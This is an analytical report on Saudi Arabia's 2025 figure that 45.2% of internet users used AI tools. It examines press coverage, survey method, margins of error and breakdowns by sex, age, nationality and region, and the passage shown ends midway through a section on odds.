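# AI tool use among Saudi internet users: the 45.2% figure for 2025

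## What did the Saudi regulator report?

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, reported that 45.2% of the country's internet users used AI tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 2025, up from 21.5% in 2024. CST publishes a statistical report every year on how people in the kingdom use the internet. The share had slightly more than doubled, which made headlines across the Saudi press in August 2026.

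### CST and its yearly report

CST is a government regulator with a broad remit. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT, 2026) defines communications as any sending or receiving of signals, text, images, sound or data, with or without wires. Its glossary also mentions documents that CST issues to people and companies. CST has published five editions of the Saudi Internet Report, the fourth covering 2024 and the fifth covering 2025.

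When it released the 2024 edition, CST (2025) wrote that the series was meant to improve digital services, help investors and entrepreneurs, and contribute to a thriving digital economy. CST measures internet use, but it also oversees the sector and wants it to grow, and its releases present most of the numbers as achievements. This affects which numbers CST highlights and how it describes them, but it is no reason to think they are wrong.

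The 2024 edition of CST's *إنترنت السعودية* (Arabic for "Saudi Internet") has about fifty pages, almost entirely charts. Its chapters cover internet penetration (the share of people who use the internet), users' habits, browsing and search, the most popular apps, gaming, network speeds and traffic, and Saudi domain names. One page covers AI tools, with the national percentage and a breakdown by sex, region and age. A ranking of the ten most-downloaded AI apps appears later, among similar rankings for shopping, banking and travel. The last page lists three sources: CST's own studies, the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, and Ookla, which measures internet speeds. The report includes no account of how CST collected its answers.

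The 2025 edition has much the same scope. CST's online overview, *Saudi Internet 2025*, lists AI adoption as a separate topic, alongside older ones such as online shopping, cloud storage and government services. CST (2026) also made the 45.2% the first finding in its July 2026 press release, whereas its May 2025 release mentioned the 21.5% only after the busiest hours of the day, the share of people browsing on phones and the popularity of local shopping sites.

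The change was unusual compared with the other headline numbers. The table compares the 2024 edition with 2025 figures from CST's release and from the Saudi daily Okaz, which reported the new edition's results on internet penetration, government services and shopping.

| Indicator | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who use AI tools | 21.5% | 45.2% |
| Internet penetration | 99% | 99.6% |
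| Internet users online for seven hours or more a day | 48.6% | 61.3% |
| Use of government e-services | 95.6% | 96% |
| Buying goods or services online | 74% | 76.9% |
| Mobile data per person per month | 48 GB | 53 GB |
| Median mobile download speed | 129.2 Mbps | 216 Mbps |
| Yearly growth in Saudi domain names | 25% | 18% |

Internet penetration and government e-services had almost no room left to grow. Online shopping had some room and rose by about three points. Of the other habits in the table, heavy daily internet use came closest to the rise in AI tool use, but its increase of 12.7 points was roughly half as large.

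### From the July release to the August headlines

CST announced the earlier figure, 21.5%, on 12 May 2025. Six days later, the English-language daily Saudi Gazette reported it in *21.5% of internet users in Saudi Arabia utilize AI tools* (2025). The figure was public in Arabic and English for more than a year before there was a new one to compare it with.

CST announced the new figure on 19 July 2026. It wrote that the adoption rate of AI tools among internet users had reached 45.2%, and that this demonstrated "strong engagement with emerging technologies". It did not mention the 21.5% from the previous year's announcement. This is a little odd, since the same release compared mobile data use with the global average and gave a yearly growth rate for domain names.

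Early coverage stayed close to the release. Al Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business daily, reported the rate on the day of the release in *45.2 % من مستخدمي الإنترنت في السعودية يتبنون أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) and correctly assigned it to "last year". On 20 July Okaz wrote that the rate had risen to 45.2%, without giving the earlier rate. By then Middle East AI News, a specialist newsletter, had published more detailed figures from the edition, by sex, age and type of use, in *45% of Saudi Internet users now use AI*, but it also gave no figure for 2024.

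News of the doubling emerged by 4 August in the trade site MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia’s AI tool usage doubles in a year*, though the article gives neither percentage. A 9 August story from the Saudi Press Agency (SPA), the state news agency, spread the news widely. The Saudi daily Alyaum posted the agency's text that evening under a headline about a "big jump", *45.2% .. قفزة كبيرة في نسبة استخدام أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمملكة* (2026). The pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried an English version, *Saudi Arabia’s Use of AI Tools Surges to 45.2%*, and Arab News published *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) on 10 August.

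These headlines appeared three weeks after CST's release. The 45.2% figure had not changed, but SPA had added the comparison. Asharq Al-Awsat and Arab News both reported that use had more than doubled, but neither printed the starting figure of 21.5%. The claim is consistent with CST's own figures, since twice 21.5% is 43%.

The 45.2% figure describes 2025, which had been over for more than seven months by 9 August 2026. This delay hardly matters for most of the indicators in CST's report, because internet penetration will not have changed much from one summer to the next. It might matter a good deal for AI tools. If use kept rising after the end of 2025, 45.2% was too low for Saudi Arabia by the time newspapers reported it. The size of any gap will not be known until CST publishes a figure for 2026, which would appear around the middle of 2027 if it follows the timetable of the last two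 editions.

### What the 45.2% is a percentage of

CST calls the figure an "adoption rate" in its 2026 release and called it the rate of use of AI tools in the 2024 edition. Both labels refer to the share of internet users whom CST counts as using such tools. The figure doesn't show that these people use AI tools habitually or have built them into their work, though "adoption" can suggest this. CST gives no definition of an AI tool and no minimum frequency of use in either publication, so the 45.2% may include people who asked ChatGPT one question as well as people who use it all day.

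Some news coverage implied that people used AI often. Saudi Gazette wrote in 2025 that 21.5% of internet users "actively" used AI applications, a word that does not appear in CST's release. Middle East AI News took the 45.2% figure as confirmation that AI had become an "everyday habit". That may well be true for many people, but a count of users does not measure how often they use AI.

The other half of the phrase, "internet users", matters less than it might seem. In many countries a percentage of internet users can be a good deal higher than the same percentage of the population, because the people who are offline drop out of the denominator (the group of which a percentage is taken). In Saudi Arabia hardly anyone is offline. CST put internet penetration at 99% in 2024, with no region below 97.1%, and at 99.6% in 2025. Its age groups run from 10 to 74. To turn the adoption rate into a share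 of all residents of those ages, one multiplies it by the penetration rate:

- for 2025, 45.2% × 99.6% ≈ 45.0%
- for 2024, 21.5% × 99% ≈ 21.3%

The correction lowers each year's figure by about a fifth of a percentage point. Internet penetration rose by only 0.6 points, so a change in the pool of internet users cannot explain the doubling.

The General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT), Saudi Arabia's national statistics office, is the other official source on technology use. It runs its own surveys of households and firms, and its results agree with CST's on this point. According to Zawya, a business news site, GASTAT's 2025 household survey found that 99% of people aged 15 to 74 used the internet, including 99.3% of Saudi citizens and 98.6% of non-Saudis. Using GASTAT's 99% instead of CST's 99.6% in the calculation for 2025 gives 44.7%. *Saudi Arabia’s internet penetration hits 99.6%* (Arab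 News, 2026) reports that GASTAT's next survey put the share at 99.6% for 2026, with 98% of individuals going online at least once a day. An "internet user" in Saudi Arabia is therefore almost any resident between childhood and old age, and usually someone who goes online daily.

Older people are the one partial exception. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that internet use among those aged 60 to 74 rose from 88.9% in 2024 to 92.8% in 2025. In that group, 14.8% of internet users used AI tools, which works out to 13.7% of everyone that age.

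If CST's measurement is right, about 45% of residents aged 10 to 74 used AI tools in 2025. The data don't support the same claim about the whole population, because CST's age groups leave out children under 10 and people over 74. "45% of Saudis" is also imprecise, because CST refers to internet users in Saudi Arabia, and many of the country's residents are foreign nationals.

The August Arab News article also cited GASTAT's finding that 33.1% of Saudi establishments used AI technologies in 2025. That figure comes from a different survey and measures the share of businesses, not internet users. A firm can count as an AI user even if only a few of its employees use the technology, so the 33.1% and 45.2% figures can't be used to check each other.

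### Two errors in the coverage

A reader who searches for the figure will find two mistakes, the first of which is the year. In its version of the August story, Okaz wrote that the rate reached 45.2% "during 2026". The Saudi magazine Sayidaty made the same mistake on 9 August and put the wrong year in its headline, *قفزة سعودية واسعة في تبني أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي لعام 2026* (2026). The figure is for 2025. CST titled the edition Saudi Internet Report 2025, and Okaz's article gives the rise in internet use among older people, from the same edition, as a change from 2024 to 2025. The confusion probably comes from the government's "Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026", which SPA's story mentioned alongside the new rate. The wrong date would move the earlier 21.5% to 2025 and make the doubling look a year more recent than it was.

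The second mistake is in the rate for ages 10 to 19, which Middle East AI News twice gave as 58.4%. The correct figure is almost certainly 53.4%, which appeared in Arab News and in Asharq Al-Awsat, which was following SPA. Those papers could have repeated an error by the agency, but Okaz also gave 53.4% when it published the full list of age groups by 25 July, two weeks before SPA's story.

The five-point difference between the two figures for teenagers changes which age group ranks first. If the figure is 58.4%, teenagers are the heaviest users and the rate falls steadily with age, as Middle East AI News described. If it is 53.4%, people in their twenties lead at 55.7%, with teenagers just behind. CST also found people in their twenties ahead in 2024, at 27.3% compared with 26.4% for those aged 10 to 19.

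## How was the figure measured, and how precise can it be?

The 45.2% almost certainly comes from a survey in which CST, or a contractor working for it, asked people whether they used AI tools, though CST has not said so outright. The 2024 edition draws on three sources but doesn't match them to particular charts: Sensor Tower's data on app downloads, Ookla's data on connection speeds, and CST's own studies. One of the 2025 results that Okaz published is how many AI users study with the tools. Finding that out requires asking users, and only CST's own studies could have done so.

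### What CST has disclosed

In the 2024 edition, CST doesn't give the number of people it asked, the wording of the question, the period the question covered or a margin of error. It also doesn't explain how it reached people, which could affect the figure a lot. Online surveys tend to reach keener technology users than door-to-door interviews do, and an Arabic-only questionnaire would miss many foreign residents. The youngest age group starts at 10, so it would also help to know whether children answered for themselves or a parent answered for them.

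The rate depends just as much on how the question is worded. "Do you use AI tools?", "Have you used an AI tool in the past three months?" and "Have you ever used one?" would produce three different rates, and the last would be the highest. CST (2025) described the 21.5% as the share of internet users who "use various types of AI tools", which would fit any of these questions.

CST's announcements of the 2025 edition are no more informative. The July 2026 release gives the rate without a sample size, and CST promises "reliable statistics" in its online overview without explaining where they come from. The press coverage includes detailed breakdowns but nothing on method. If the 2025 edition has a methods note, it has not appeared in the public discussion of the figure.

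CST gives a fuller explanation in its 2025 report on customers' experience of telecoms companies. It includes two pages of definitions, including one for "call centre", and says the results are based on field surveys during 2025. That report also gives no sample size.

### How GASTAT documents its household survey

GASTAT publishes much more about its own survey of household technology use. Its *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics* (2026) covers the 2025 round, which sampled 19,820 households in two stages. GASTAT divided the country into strata by governorate and by urban or rural location, and drew a random sample of small counting areas within each stratum. It then selected 20 households from each chosen area, which works out at 991 areas. Stratifying ensures that small governorates appear in the sample. Visiting 20 households in one area reduces travel but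 makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

Interviewers collected the answers over 28 days, using an electronic form with more than 150 rules that block inconsistent entries. The questions on internet use referred to the three months before the visit, so by an internet user GASTAT means roughly someone who went online in that period. CST has not given a period for the use of AI tools.

GASTAT then weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample would resemble the population. Each person's weight started from their chance of selection. GASTAT raised the weights to make up for people who didn't respond, and adjusted them again to match population projections by age, sex, nationality and region. Nationality is important in Saudi Arabia because foreign nationals make up 44.4% of residents, and 77.2% of them are male, according to GASTAT's *Population Estimates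 Publication 2024*.

GASTAT's documentation has its own problems. Its table of response outcomes adds up to 40,817 cases, about twice the number of sampled households, and only 41% of those cases provided complete data, against a planned response rate of 80%. In Al-Baha, a small region, the table has 2,864 outcomes for 740 households. The notes to the sample-size formula also mention the proportion of people who performed Umrah, the lesser pilgrimage to Mecca, more than once. That must have come from another survey, and perhaps the response table did too. Still, outsiders can spot these problems and ask GASTAT about them, whereas CST has published no comparable documentation.

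GASTAT's survey offers no substitute for the 45.2% figure. None of the questionnaire's 12 section titles mentions AI. A broader section such as "digital content" could include a question about AI, but AI is also missing from GASTAT's list of the main variables it publishes.

GASTAT (2026) announced the next round's results on 1 November 2026, with figures for social networks, video, audio, games, shopping and government services, but none for AI. Arab News's coverage had no AI figure either. GASTAT may have asked about AI without publicising the results.

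This omission is curious because GASTAT already asks businesses about AI, as Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* shows. Statistics offices elsewhere ask households about it. In Bulgaria, the National Statistical Institute's 2025 household survey found that 22.5% of people used generative AI, which produces text or images on request (*ICT usage in households and by individuals*).

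### Where CST's and GASTAT's results overlap

GASTAT has no AI figure to compare with CST's, but both bodies publish results on several of the same habits. If CST's respondents were unusual, some of that should show when those results are compared. The CST figures come from Okaz, with those on devices and places of use taken from a separate Okaz article. GASTAT's 2025 results were reported by Zawya.

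| Share of people who | CST, 2025 | GASTAT, 2025 | GASTAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 99.6% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Use government services online | 96% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Shop online | 76.9% | 71% | 74.5% |
| Go online at home | 77.5% | – | 99.3% |
| Go online with a computer (GASTAT: laptop) | 47.4% | – | 13.9% |
| Go online with a tablet | 39.2% | – | 12.3% |

The surveys nearly agree on internet use and government services, and CST's figure for online shopping is about six points higher than GASTAT's for the same year. They differ much more on devices. Some of the difference for computers may come from desktops, which GASTAT's laptop figure leaves out, but that doesn't explain why CST's share for tablets is more than three times GASTAT's.

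CST's respondents may own more devices than the average resident. People with a tablet and a computer are probably also more likely to use ChatGPT, in which case 45.2% would be too high. But CST's respondents also reported less internet use at home, which is not what we would expect from people with more devices. CST evidently let people name several places, because its shares for home, work and on the move add up to about 203%, so the two surveys may have asked different questions. The tablet gap is a fairly weak reason to suspect that CST's AI rate is too high while its questions remain unpublished.

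A private survey by the consulting firm Deloitte (2026) offers some evidence the other way. It covered 1,000 people aged 18 to 50 in Saudi Arabia, a sample Deloitte describes as nationally representative, and found that 66% used AI tools, up from 49% a year earlier. CST's 2025 rates for ages 20 to 49, weighted by population, average about 47%, which is close to Deloitte's earlier figure and almost 19 points below its later one. The fairer comparison depends on when the two organisations did their interviews, and CST has disclosed only the year.

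### Do CST's own numbers fit together?

Even without a methods note, one can check whether CST's numbers agree with each other. The overall rate is an average of the rates for women (52.8%) and men (39.4%), weighted by how many there are of each. This makes it possible to work backwards to the share of women, *w*, among the internet users in CST's weighted results:

52.8*w* + 39.4(1 − *w*) = 45.2

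*w* = (45.2 − 39.4) / (52.8 − 39.4) = 5.8 / 13.4 ≈ 43%

Rounding in the published rates could change the implied share of women by less than a percentage point either way. Other results from the 2025 edition imply almost the same share. Okaz reported that 63.8% of women and 59.4% of men spent seven hours or more a day online, with 61.3% overall, which again implies 43%. The 2025 online shopping rates imply 43.5%, and the AI rates in the 2024 edition imply 42%.

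The results on what people use AI for allow a stricter test. Okaz reported that 42.4% of women who use AI tools study with them, compared with 32.9% of men and 37.7% of all AI users. Those three figures are consistent only if women make up 50.5% of AI users. The adoption rates give nearly the same share (43.3% × 52.8 / 45.2 = 50.6%). This agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, so CST's arithmetic looks sound, and the AI results probably come from one survey with one set of weights.

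A female share of 43% is too high for Saudi Arabia's population. GLMM's *Saudi Arabia*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration, reproduces GASTAT's population estimates for mid-2024 by age, sex and nationality. The groups aged 10 to 74 total 29.7 million people, of whom 35.8% were female. Nearly everyone is online, so the female share of internet users should be about the same. CST's results therefore seem to give women about seven points too much weight, most likely because they include too few foreign men.

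Using the official share of women lowers the overall rate by only one point, from the published 45.2% to 39.4 + 0.358 × 13.4 = 44.2%. This correction assumes that the men CST missed use AI tools as much as the men it reached. If the missed men use them much less, the true rate is lower still.

Age provides another check. The table applies CST's 2025 rates to the population figures from GLMM.

| Age | Population (millions) | AI adoption rate | Implied AI users (millions) |
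|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 5.0 | 53.4% | 2.7 |
| 20–29 | 7.2 | 55.7% | 4.0 |
| 30–39 | 8.2 | 46.2% | 3.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.3 | 37.8% | 2.0 |
| 50–59 | 2.6 | 27.4% | 0.7 |
| 60–74 | 1.4 | 14.8% | 0.2 |
| Total | 29.7 | 45.1% | 13.4 |

The result, 45.1%, is within a tenth of a point of CST's figure, and excluding the 7.2% of people aged 60 to 74 who are offline brings it to 45.2%. The same calculation with the 2024 rates gives 21.4%, compared with the published 21.5%. Of the conflicting rates for teenagers, 53.4% fits better than the 58.4% from Middle East AI News, which raises the total to about 46%.

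The match shows that CST gave the age groups roughly the right weights, because a plain average of the six rates would be only 39.2%. But using the ages of Saudi citizens alone gives 45.7%, which is also close. The age check would therefore produce a close match even if CST had reached far too few foreigners, so it can't answer the question raised by the share of women.

### How many people is that?

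Multiplying the 29.7 million residents aged 10 to 74 by the internet penetration rate and the adoption rate gives:

29.7 million × 99.6% × 45.2% ≈ 13.4 million people

The same method gives about 6.3 million for 2024. Both numbers use the mid-2024 population, the latest total on DataSaudi, a government data portal. The population has probably grown since, and Internet Society's *Saudi Arabia*, a country profile by an international non-profit, puts it at just under 37 million in 2025, or 4.7% more. With that population and the same mix of ages, the 2025 count would be 14.0 million. If we instead keep the 2024 population and correct the share of women, the count falls to 13.1 million. A figure of 13 to 14 million seems reasonable if CST's rates are about right.

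Applying 45.2% to all 35.3 million residents gives 16 million AI tool users, which is too many because about 5.6 million residents are outside CST's age range.

### How large could the margin of error be?

A survey reaches only some of the population, so its result will differ a little from the true rate by chance. The margin of error describes how large this difference is likely to be. For a percentage, at the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is:

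margin = 1.96 × √(*D* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the rate, *n* is the number of respondents and *D* is the design effect, the loss of precision from sampling in clusters. Neighbours tend to resemble each other in income, age and habits, so 20 households from one area provide less information than 20 spread across a region. With a design effect of 2.5, a survey of 1,000 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 400. GASTAT planned its household survey with regional design effects between 2.48 and 3.875.

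Suppose CST had 1,000 respondents in a region where about half of internet users used AI tools. The sample size is purely an assumption for the sake of the example. With a design effect of 2.5, the margin is:

1.96 × √(2.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

A published rate of 50% would then be compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 55%. The margin would be 3.1 points without clustering and 6.1 points with GASTAT's highest design effect. For a difference between two such regions, the margin is 6.9 points, so the 0.6-point gap between Medina and Riyadh in CST's 2025 ranking would be too small to show which was ahead.

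The national figure would be more precise. A thousand respondents in each of the 13 regions makes 13,000, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points, or somewhat more once CST had weighted the large regions up and the small ones down. The decimal in "45.2%" would still mean little, because a margin of a tenth of a point would require about 2.4 million respondents. "About 45%" is a fairer way to state the result.

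The rise of 23.7 points since 2024 is far too large to be sampling noise. Even if CST had surveyed only 1,000 people nationwide each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 6 points. A change of method between the two editions could have affected the figures more than sampling error.

The formula also covers only random sampling error. It leaves out errors from a sample with too few foreign men or a question that people understand in different ways, and a larger sample would fix neither. For the national rate, these errors probably matter more than chance.

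### What a yes-or-no measure hides

CST counts each internet user as either using AI tools or not, and has reported no daily or weekly rate. GASTAT measures how often people use the internet, and finds that nearly all internet users go online daily. The gap between users and daily users could easily be much larger for AI tools.

There is slightly more information on how broadly people use the tools. The shares for the eight purposes that Okaz listed add up to 254.5%, so the average AI user named about two and a half of them. That suggests many people use AI for more than one purpose, but someone who translated one menu and looked up one fact would also count under two. CST's published results also don't separate paying subscribers from users of free versions, which usually have tighter limits.

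AI inside other products is harder still to classify. Some search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, and some messaging apps include an AI assistant. According to the 2024 edition, 92.2% of internet users used WhatsApp, and Google was the most popular search engine (CST). If CST counted AI features in products this common, the true rate might be far above 45%. If it meant only separate applications such as ChatGPT, many respondents would have had to guess whether built-in features counted, and someone who reads AI summaries every day could truthfully answer no.

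## Who uses AI tools in Saudi Arabia, and why do women lead?

Women and younger people were the most likely to use AI tools in both 2024 and 2025. Slightly more than half of female internet users used them in 2025, compared with about two in five male users. The table combines the rates in CST's 2024 edition with the 2025 rates that Okaz published.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
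| Women | 27.7% | 52.8% | +25.1 |
| Men | 17.0% | 39.4% | +22.4 |
| Ages 10–19 | 26.4% | 53.4% | +27.0 |
| Ages 20–29 | 27.3% | 55.7% | +28.4 |
| Ages 30–39 | 20.8% | 46.2% | +25.4 |
| Ages 40–49 | 17.2% | 37.8% | +20.6 |
| Ages 50–59 | 13.5% | 27.4% | +13.9 |
| Ages 60–74 | 6.2% | 14.8% | +8.6 |
| All internet users | 21.5% | 45.2% | +23.7 |

The 2024 rate of 27.7% must be the women's rate, because arithmetic gives that group a weight of only about 42% in the overall rate, and men are well over half of the population.

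From the twenties onwards, use falls with each age group, by 8 to 13 percentage points at a time in 2025. The groups ranked in the same order in 2024 and 2025, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, except for the lead of people in their twenties over teenagers. That lead was only 0.9 points in 2024 and 2.3 in 2025, so it's safer to treat the two groups as level. Lack of internet access explains little of the low rate among people aged 60 to 74, since most of them are online.

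People in their twenties and thirties make up almost 60% of AI users, partly because these are the two largest age groups.

### A wider gap and a smaller ratio

Whether women's lead grew or shrank depends on how one measures it:

- in 2024, 27.7 − 17.0 = 10.7 points, and 27.7 / 17.0 = 1.63
- in 2025, 52.8 − 39.4 = 13.4 points, and 52.8 / 39.4 = 1.34

Women's rate of AI tool use rose 25.1 points to 52.8%, while men's rose 22.4 points to 39.4%, so the gap widened from 10.7 points to 13.4. The ratio of women's rate to men's fell from 1.63 to 1.34 because men started from a much lower rate, which made their smaller gain larger in proportion.

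The falling ratio of women's use to men's is weak evidence that men are catching up. Ratios like this tend to shrink as a technology spreads, because no group can go above 100%. Women's rate can be at most twice men's when half of men use AI tools, and at most 1.25 times men's when 80% do. The ratio for non-use rose, with men 1.15 times as likely as women not to use the tools in 2024 and 1.28 times as likely in 2025.

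The gap may be more useful expressed as a delay. If women's rate rose steadily between the two surveys, it passed men's 2025 rate of 39.4% a little under halfway through, so men in 2025 were about six months behind women.

The widening could also be sampling error. If CST had 13,000 respondents each year and a design effect of 2.5, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 3.6 points, and the gap widened by only 2.7. Women's lead itself is much more certain. Even with 1,000 respondents nationwide, the margin of error on the 2025 gap would be about 10 points, and women were also ahead the year before.

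### Could migrant workers explain it?

Women lead in AI tool use in Saudi Arabia, although surveys in many other countries find men ahead. The main possible explanation is that many of the country's men are migrant workers, who would lower the average for men if they use AI tools less than Saudi citizens do.

The difference in composition is very large. According to GLMM's population table, the residents aged 10 to 74 include:

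- 7.47 million Saudi men and 11.61 million foreign men
- 7.50 million Saudi women and 3.13 million foreign women

Foreigners are therefore 61% of the men and 29% of the women. Most of the foreign men came to work. Foreigners held 14.1 million of the country's 18.2 million jobs in mid-2025, according to Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025*, and household workers, such as drivers and cleaners, made up 22.7% of everyone employed. Many people in such jobs may well have little use for ChatGPT.

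Neither CST nor the press appears to have published AI rates by nationality, so the explanation can't be tested directly. But we can ask how low the rate among foreign men would have to be. Suppose Saudi men used AI tools at the same rate as women, 52.8%, and call the rate among foreign men *x*:

0.391 × 52.8 + 0.609*x* = 39.4

*x* = (39.4 − 20.6) / 0.609 ≈ 31%

A rate of 31% is quite believable. It is a little above the rate for people in their fifties.

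This calculation uses the official population, but CST's results seem to include too few foreign men. If that is the only reason women are overrepresented in the results, foreign men make up about 46% of the men in them instead of 61%. Their rate of AI tool use would then have to be about 24% to bring the men's average down to 39.4%.

That would affect the headline figure too. If 24% of foreign men use AI tools and CST gave them too little weight, the true national rate is about 41.5%, almost four points below the published one. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a breakdown by nationality would be useful.

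The calculation is also generous to the composition explanation, because women's 52.8% is itself an average of Saudi and foreign women. If foreign women also used AI tools at a rate of 31%, Saudi women would be at 62%, still about nine points ahead of Saudi men. For nationality to account for the entire gap, men and women of the same nationality would need equal rates. Saudis are 70.6% of women and 39.1% of men, a difference of 31.4 points before rounding, so the gap between Saudis and foreigners would have to be:

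13.4 / 0.314 ≈ 43 points

That works out at about 65% for Saudis and 23% for foreigners, which is possible but a lot to ask.

CST's results also count against an explanation based on nationality alone. They imply that women make up about half of AI users. If men and women of the same nationality used AI tools at equal rates, men should be a clear majority of users, because Saudi men and women are almost equal in number and foreign men outnumber foreign women by nearly four to one. Either Saudi women use AI tools more than Saudi men do, or CST also gave Saudi men too little weight.

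Age explains only about half a point of the gap between women and men. Applying CST's age-group rates to the actual ages of each sex gives 45.5% for women and 44.9% for men.

### What online shopping suggests

Women lead men by more in online shopping than in AI use. In the 2024 edition, 84.8% of women and 66% of men bought things online (the same arithmetic identifies the women's rate). The 2025 rates were 85.6% and 70.2%, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *95.3 % من مشتريات التسوق الإلكتروني في السعودية لمتاجر محلية* (2026).

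CST's other results don't give much support to the idea that women in Saudi Arabia lead in AI tool use because they are keener on digital services in general. By the same arithmetic, men were ahead in 2024 on WhatsApp (94.4% to 89.1%), YouTube (84.9% to 73.1%) and government e-services (96.8% to 93.9%), while women led on Snapchat (86.3% to 73.6%) and Instagram (48.8% to 40.6%). This mixed pattern also makes it less likely that CST happened to reach women who were unusually active online.

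Online shopping is a better test of composition because GASTAT publishes rates for Saudi citizens. In 2025, 82.8% of Saudi women and 77.6% of Saudi men shopped online, according to MEA Tech Watch's *99.3% of Saudis and 98.6% of non-Saudis use internet* (2026). The article describes 80.2% as Saudis' share of all online shoppers, but that figure is exactly midway between the two rates, so it must be the share of Saudis who shop online.

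So the gap was 5.2 points among Saudis, compared with 15.4 points among all of CST's respondents in the same year. In the following round, GASTAT (2026) reported 86.8% for Saudi women and 83.1% for Saudi men, a gap of 3.7 points. Differences between the surveys may explain some of the contrast with CST, but most of women's apparent lead in shopping disappears when only Saudis are counted.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much nationality could matter for AI use. If 80.2% of Saudis and 71% of everyone shopped online, the rate among foreigners was about 63%, or 17 points lower. The 2026 results imply a gap of about 20 points. If the gap in AI use were similar, the different mix of Saudis and foreigners among women and men would account for five or six of the 13.4 points between the sexes. The nationality gap might well be larger for AI, which is newer than online shopping and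 arguably less useful to someone who drives or cleans for a living. The AI figures aren't split by nationality, but my best reading is that the mix explains a large part of women's lead and leaves some of it unexplained.

### Study and work

Education probably accounts for some of the rest. Among AI users, 42.4% of women and 32.9% of men study with the tools. Multiplying by the adoption rates turns these into shares of all internet users:

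- women: 52.8% × 42.4% ≈ 22.4%
- men: 39.4% × 32.9% ≈ 13.0%

The share of women who study with AI tools is 9.4 points higher than the share of men, a gap equal to about 70% of women's overall lead. The share who use AI tools but don't study with them is only four points higher among women. This doesn't prove that studying led more women to use AI, because many who study with it would presumably use it anyway.

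The education explanation also overlaps with differences in age and nationality between men and women. Only 4% of foreign men aged 10 to 74 are under 20, compared with 28% of Saudi men, so few foreign men are at school. Across all nationalities, 34% of women in CST's age range are under 25, compared with 23% of men. Comparing Saudi women with Saudi men of the same age would show whether women are keener to study with AI or just more likely to be students.

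A school statistics competition offers weak evidence that Saudi girls are keener on AI tools than boys are. GASTAT runs the competition with the Ministry of Education, and about 1.2 million of the 1.82 million pupils who took part in 2026 were girls. But entering a statistics competition is very different from using ChatGPT, and schools may have influenced who entered.

Men are more likely than women to have a job, but this does little to raise their rate of AI use because few people use the tools for work. Only 17.3% of AI users do work tasks with them, which is about 8% of internet users. In the second quarter of 2026, 33.7% of Saudi women were in work, compared with 63.9% of Saudi men and 94.6% of foreign men, according to DataSaudi. The type of job many foreign men have may even lower the rate for men.

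### From Tabuk to Jazan

The regional differences are larger than the gap between women and men. Okaz published the 2025 rates for all 13 regions:

| Region | AI adoption rate, 2025 | Difference from national rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tabuk | 58.5% | +13.3 |
| Eastern Province | 53.8% | +8.6 |
| Medina | 50.8% | +5.6 |
| Riyadh | 50.2% | +5.0 |
| Aseer | 48.9% | +3.7 |
| Qassim | 46.6% | +1.4 |
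| Al-Baha | 46.6% | +1.4 |
| Mecca | 43.2% | −2.0 |
| Northern Borders | 42.0% | −3.2 |
| Hail | 39.7% | −5.5 |
| Al-Jouf | 35.1% | −10.1 |
| Najran | 32.2% | −13.0 |
| Jazan | 30.7% | −14.5 |

In 2025, the rate in Tabuk, in the north-west, was 27.8 points higher than in Jazan, in the far south-west, which came last. In 2024, regional rates ranged from 9.5% to 30.5%, a gap of 21 points. As with women and men, the gap grew in points, but the ratio between the highest and lowest rates fell from 3.2 to 1.9. Jazan's 2025 rate was slightly higher than the leading region's rate a year earlier.

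Chance can't plausibly explain the 27.8-point gap between the top and bottom regions. With 1,000 respondents per region, the margin of error on a difference between two regions would be about 7 points. A 27.8-point gap would fall within the margin only if CST had surveyed fewer than 60 people in each region. Chance also can't plausibly explain the 15-point gap between Riyadh and Al-Jouf, unless the regional samples were very small.

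The order of neighbouring regions in the ranking is much less certain. The 7-point gap between Riyadh and Mecca is borderline with 1,000 respondents in each. It would be clear if CST divided its sample as GASTAT does, with 3,440 households in Riyadh and 2,820 in Mecca, because the margin of error would fall to about 4 points. Tabuk's 4.7-point lead over the Eastern Province would be within the margin even with samples of 1,020 households, the number GASTAT's design gives Tabuk, and chance often slightly inflates the top figure in a list of 13 regions.

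The causes of the real regional differences are harder to establish. Internet access doesn't explain them, since nearly everyone is online in every region. The balance of women and men can't be the main cause either, because at the national rates a region with only women would be just 13.4 points ahead of a region with only men. Age alone could produce a gap as large as the one between Tabuk and Jazan only if, roughly, everyone in one region were in their twenties and everyone in the other were in their fifties.

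Some of the leading regions also rank high on other digital habits. The Eastern Province had the highest rate of online shopping in 2025, at 85.2%, and Tabuk and Qassim led in the use of government e-services, according to Communicate Online's *95% of Saudi online purchases go to local retailers*. The e-services result isn't very informative, because every region was between 91.8% and 98.3% in 2024. The shopping result is more informative and would fit with higher incomes or more office jobs in the Eastern Province, a centre of the oil industry, but neither would obviously put Tabuk first. Differences in schooling, the mix of nationalities or whom CST managed to reach could also matter, but CST doesn't break down its regional rates by any of these.

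## Did use really double in a year?

By CST's figures, the share of internet users who use AI tools slightly more than doubled, from 21.5% to 45.2%. That is a ratio of 2.10, or a rise of 23.7 percentage points. Neither the ratio nor the rise is a very good guide to how fast the tools spread, because a percentage can't go above 100. A share can double twice from 21.5% but not even once from 60%, however keen people are to use the tools.

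### Why odds are a fairer measure

Odds get around this ceiling. The odds of use are the number of users for every non-user:

- in 2024, 21.5 / 78.5 = 0.27
- in 2025, 45.2 / 54.8 = 0.82

There was about one user for every four non-users in 2024, and about four for every five in 2025. The odds tripled.

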